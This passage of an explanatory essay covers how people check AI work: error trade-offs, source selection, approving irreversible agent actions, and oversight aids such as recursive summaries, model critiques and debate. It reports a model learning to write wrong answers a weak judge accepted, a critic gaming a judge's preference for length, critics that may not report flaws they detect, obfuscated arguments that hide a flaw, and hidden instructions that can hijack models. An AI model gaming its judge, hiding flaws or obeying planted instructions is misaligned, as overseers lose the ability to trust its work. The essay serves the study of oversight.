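Even if the steps work, the most valuable jobs may not fit them. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, which is more advice than transformation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates that an AI system working alone saves 0.78 hours per task compared with an unaided expert. Only 0.21 of those hours come from giving the expert AI assistance, and most of the rest come from removing the expert. A policy that keeps an expert in the process would give up most of those savings.

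Reworking supplied text is already common at work, and proofs and tested programs can be valuable and checkable without a source text. An employer can also learn little from a time saving without knowing how many additional errors came with it.

Lijo illustrates this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0 percent of them got the right answer. Those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 percent got it right. The first group saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

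The objection still holds for work whose value lies mainly in the judgement, such as deciding what a company should sell. For such work, the policy can make the supporting facts more reliable but can't make the decision checkable.

Someone also has to choose the sources and the question before any checking begins. If the council approves only reports by the contractor that built the pumps, every sentence may match its extract while the report omits the residents' complaints. A report on "why maintenance costs rose" may not cover whether the council needed the pumps. The best safeguard is to have someone with a different interest in the outcome review the source list and the question, though this review relies on judgement rather than checking.

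Experts can disagree about such judgements. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, three reviewers with doctoral-level training assessed 280 runs, partly on whether the research design could support its conclusions. Even with a standard rubric, their average agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study counts it as a success for the process if the lead researcher refuses to publish because of a design flaw. This rule is useful for organizations because a reviewer whose employer counts every stopped project as a failure has a reason to let bad ones through.

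Checking each part of a report doesn't guarantee that the whole is sound, either. Small risks add up over many steps, and accurate parts can still be combined wrongly. For example, one station may log every stoppage as a failure, while another logs only those lasting more than an hour. Extracts from both logs would be accurate, but comparing the two totals would be misleading.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a more difficult case, where a model splits an argument into many parts so that exactly one is wrong and neither the model nor its opponent can feasibly find out which. The paper proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw. For ordinary reports, the practical remedy is to trace the few conclusions that people will act on back to the full documents, and to look for places where the report combines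 figures from different sources.

Supplied documents can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, so a system that reads material from strangers should have as few permissions as possible.

Checking an agent's action after it happens may be too late. A user can compare a drafted email with their notes and fix any errors, but they can't take the email back after it has gone to a customer. Tomašev and colleagues therefore distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, deleting a database or making a trade. The agent can prepare an irreversible action for a person to check, and a program can then carry out exactly what the person approved.

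This may be practical because such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* cites messages to outside recipients as an example. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval for about four. Irreversible actions are hard to recognize in advance, though, since a change to a file may be reversible until another system reads it.

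Finally, a company that checks its work may lose customers to one that doesn't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this pressure will grow. In their model, the cost of automating work falls as computing improves, while the cost of checking that work depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Companies then gain by releasing unchecked work, because they keep the profit and other people bear much of the risk.

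Companies under competitive pressure to skip checks are unlikely to keep checking voluntarily where customers can't see the difference in quality. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, and Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. Either would reduce the advantage of skipping checks, but a liability rule works only if someone can trace the harm to the company, and a compulsory check can become a formality. Where a missed error costs the company itself more than the check, the company has its own reason to check, and a competitor that skips the check to work faster may be making a mistake.

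### Aids for work that people cannot check directly

Some work is too long or specialized for a person to check even when split up. Researchers have tried to help people judge such work with recursive summaries, model-written critiques and debates between models.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize novels far longer than it could read at once. The model summarized short sections, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People rated each step against its immediate input, so they didn't have to read the book. Ratings of whole-book summaries from people who had read the book would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

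The researchers paid people to read 40 popular new books and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate steps. Errors accumulated from one level to the next, and some details mattered only in a wider context. For example, in a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted to dance.

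Accumulating errors remain a problem in models newer than GPT-3. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that merging summaries can amplify hallucinations, and that giving the model relevant passages from the original at each merge improves the result. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that assigns one agent to each document, uses the same remedy. A person using recursive summaries would also be wise to open the original wherever an important claim first appears. Many current models can read a whole book at once, but this doesn't reduce the number of pages a person has to read to check their work.

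Critiques are useful when the person can judge a fault but might not notice it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and also 50 percent more of the flaws that other people had been asked to write into misleading summaries. One summary described a medieval kingdom with a hard-working king, and the critique pointed out that it omitted the story's setting, a video game. A support check would miss that omission.

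The method depends on the critic reporting the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between recognizing a flawed answer and explaining the flaw was smaller in larger models. If a model can detect a flaw without explaining it, an empty critique is weak evidence that the summary is sound.

Later critics find many more errors, but false alarms have become a serious problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an earlier study found that a critic working with a person invented fewer bugs than the critic alone.

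Adding more critics may not help if they share the same mistake. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to look for reasons to reject the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Critics can also have trouble separating serious faults from minor ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several measures, including technical accuracy, but complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging which problems mattered most.

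In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of people who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

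The single adviser is closer to ordinary chatbot use than the debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer in practice is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Asking for the best case against an answer may therefore be worthwhile. But people still chose the wrong statement about 42 percent of the time after a debate, which is far too often to rely on debate alone.

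AI judges weaker than the debaters benefited less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted vote brought people to 65.3 percent accuracy but did not significantly improve the accuracy of groups of AI judges.

Debate has shown more promise as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before declining. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct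 answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real faults. It is also uncertain whether debate can be used to oversee much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

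Debate seems to help most when the debaters have a source text that the judge can't see. In the research that Carro and colleagues review, debate did better than a single adviser under that condition, but without such an advantage it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models instead cooperate to narrow their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. For a 300-page contract, that point might be whether clause 14 overrides clause 9, which a person could settle by reading two paragraphs.
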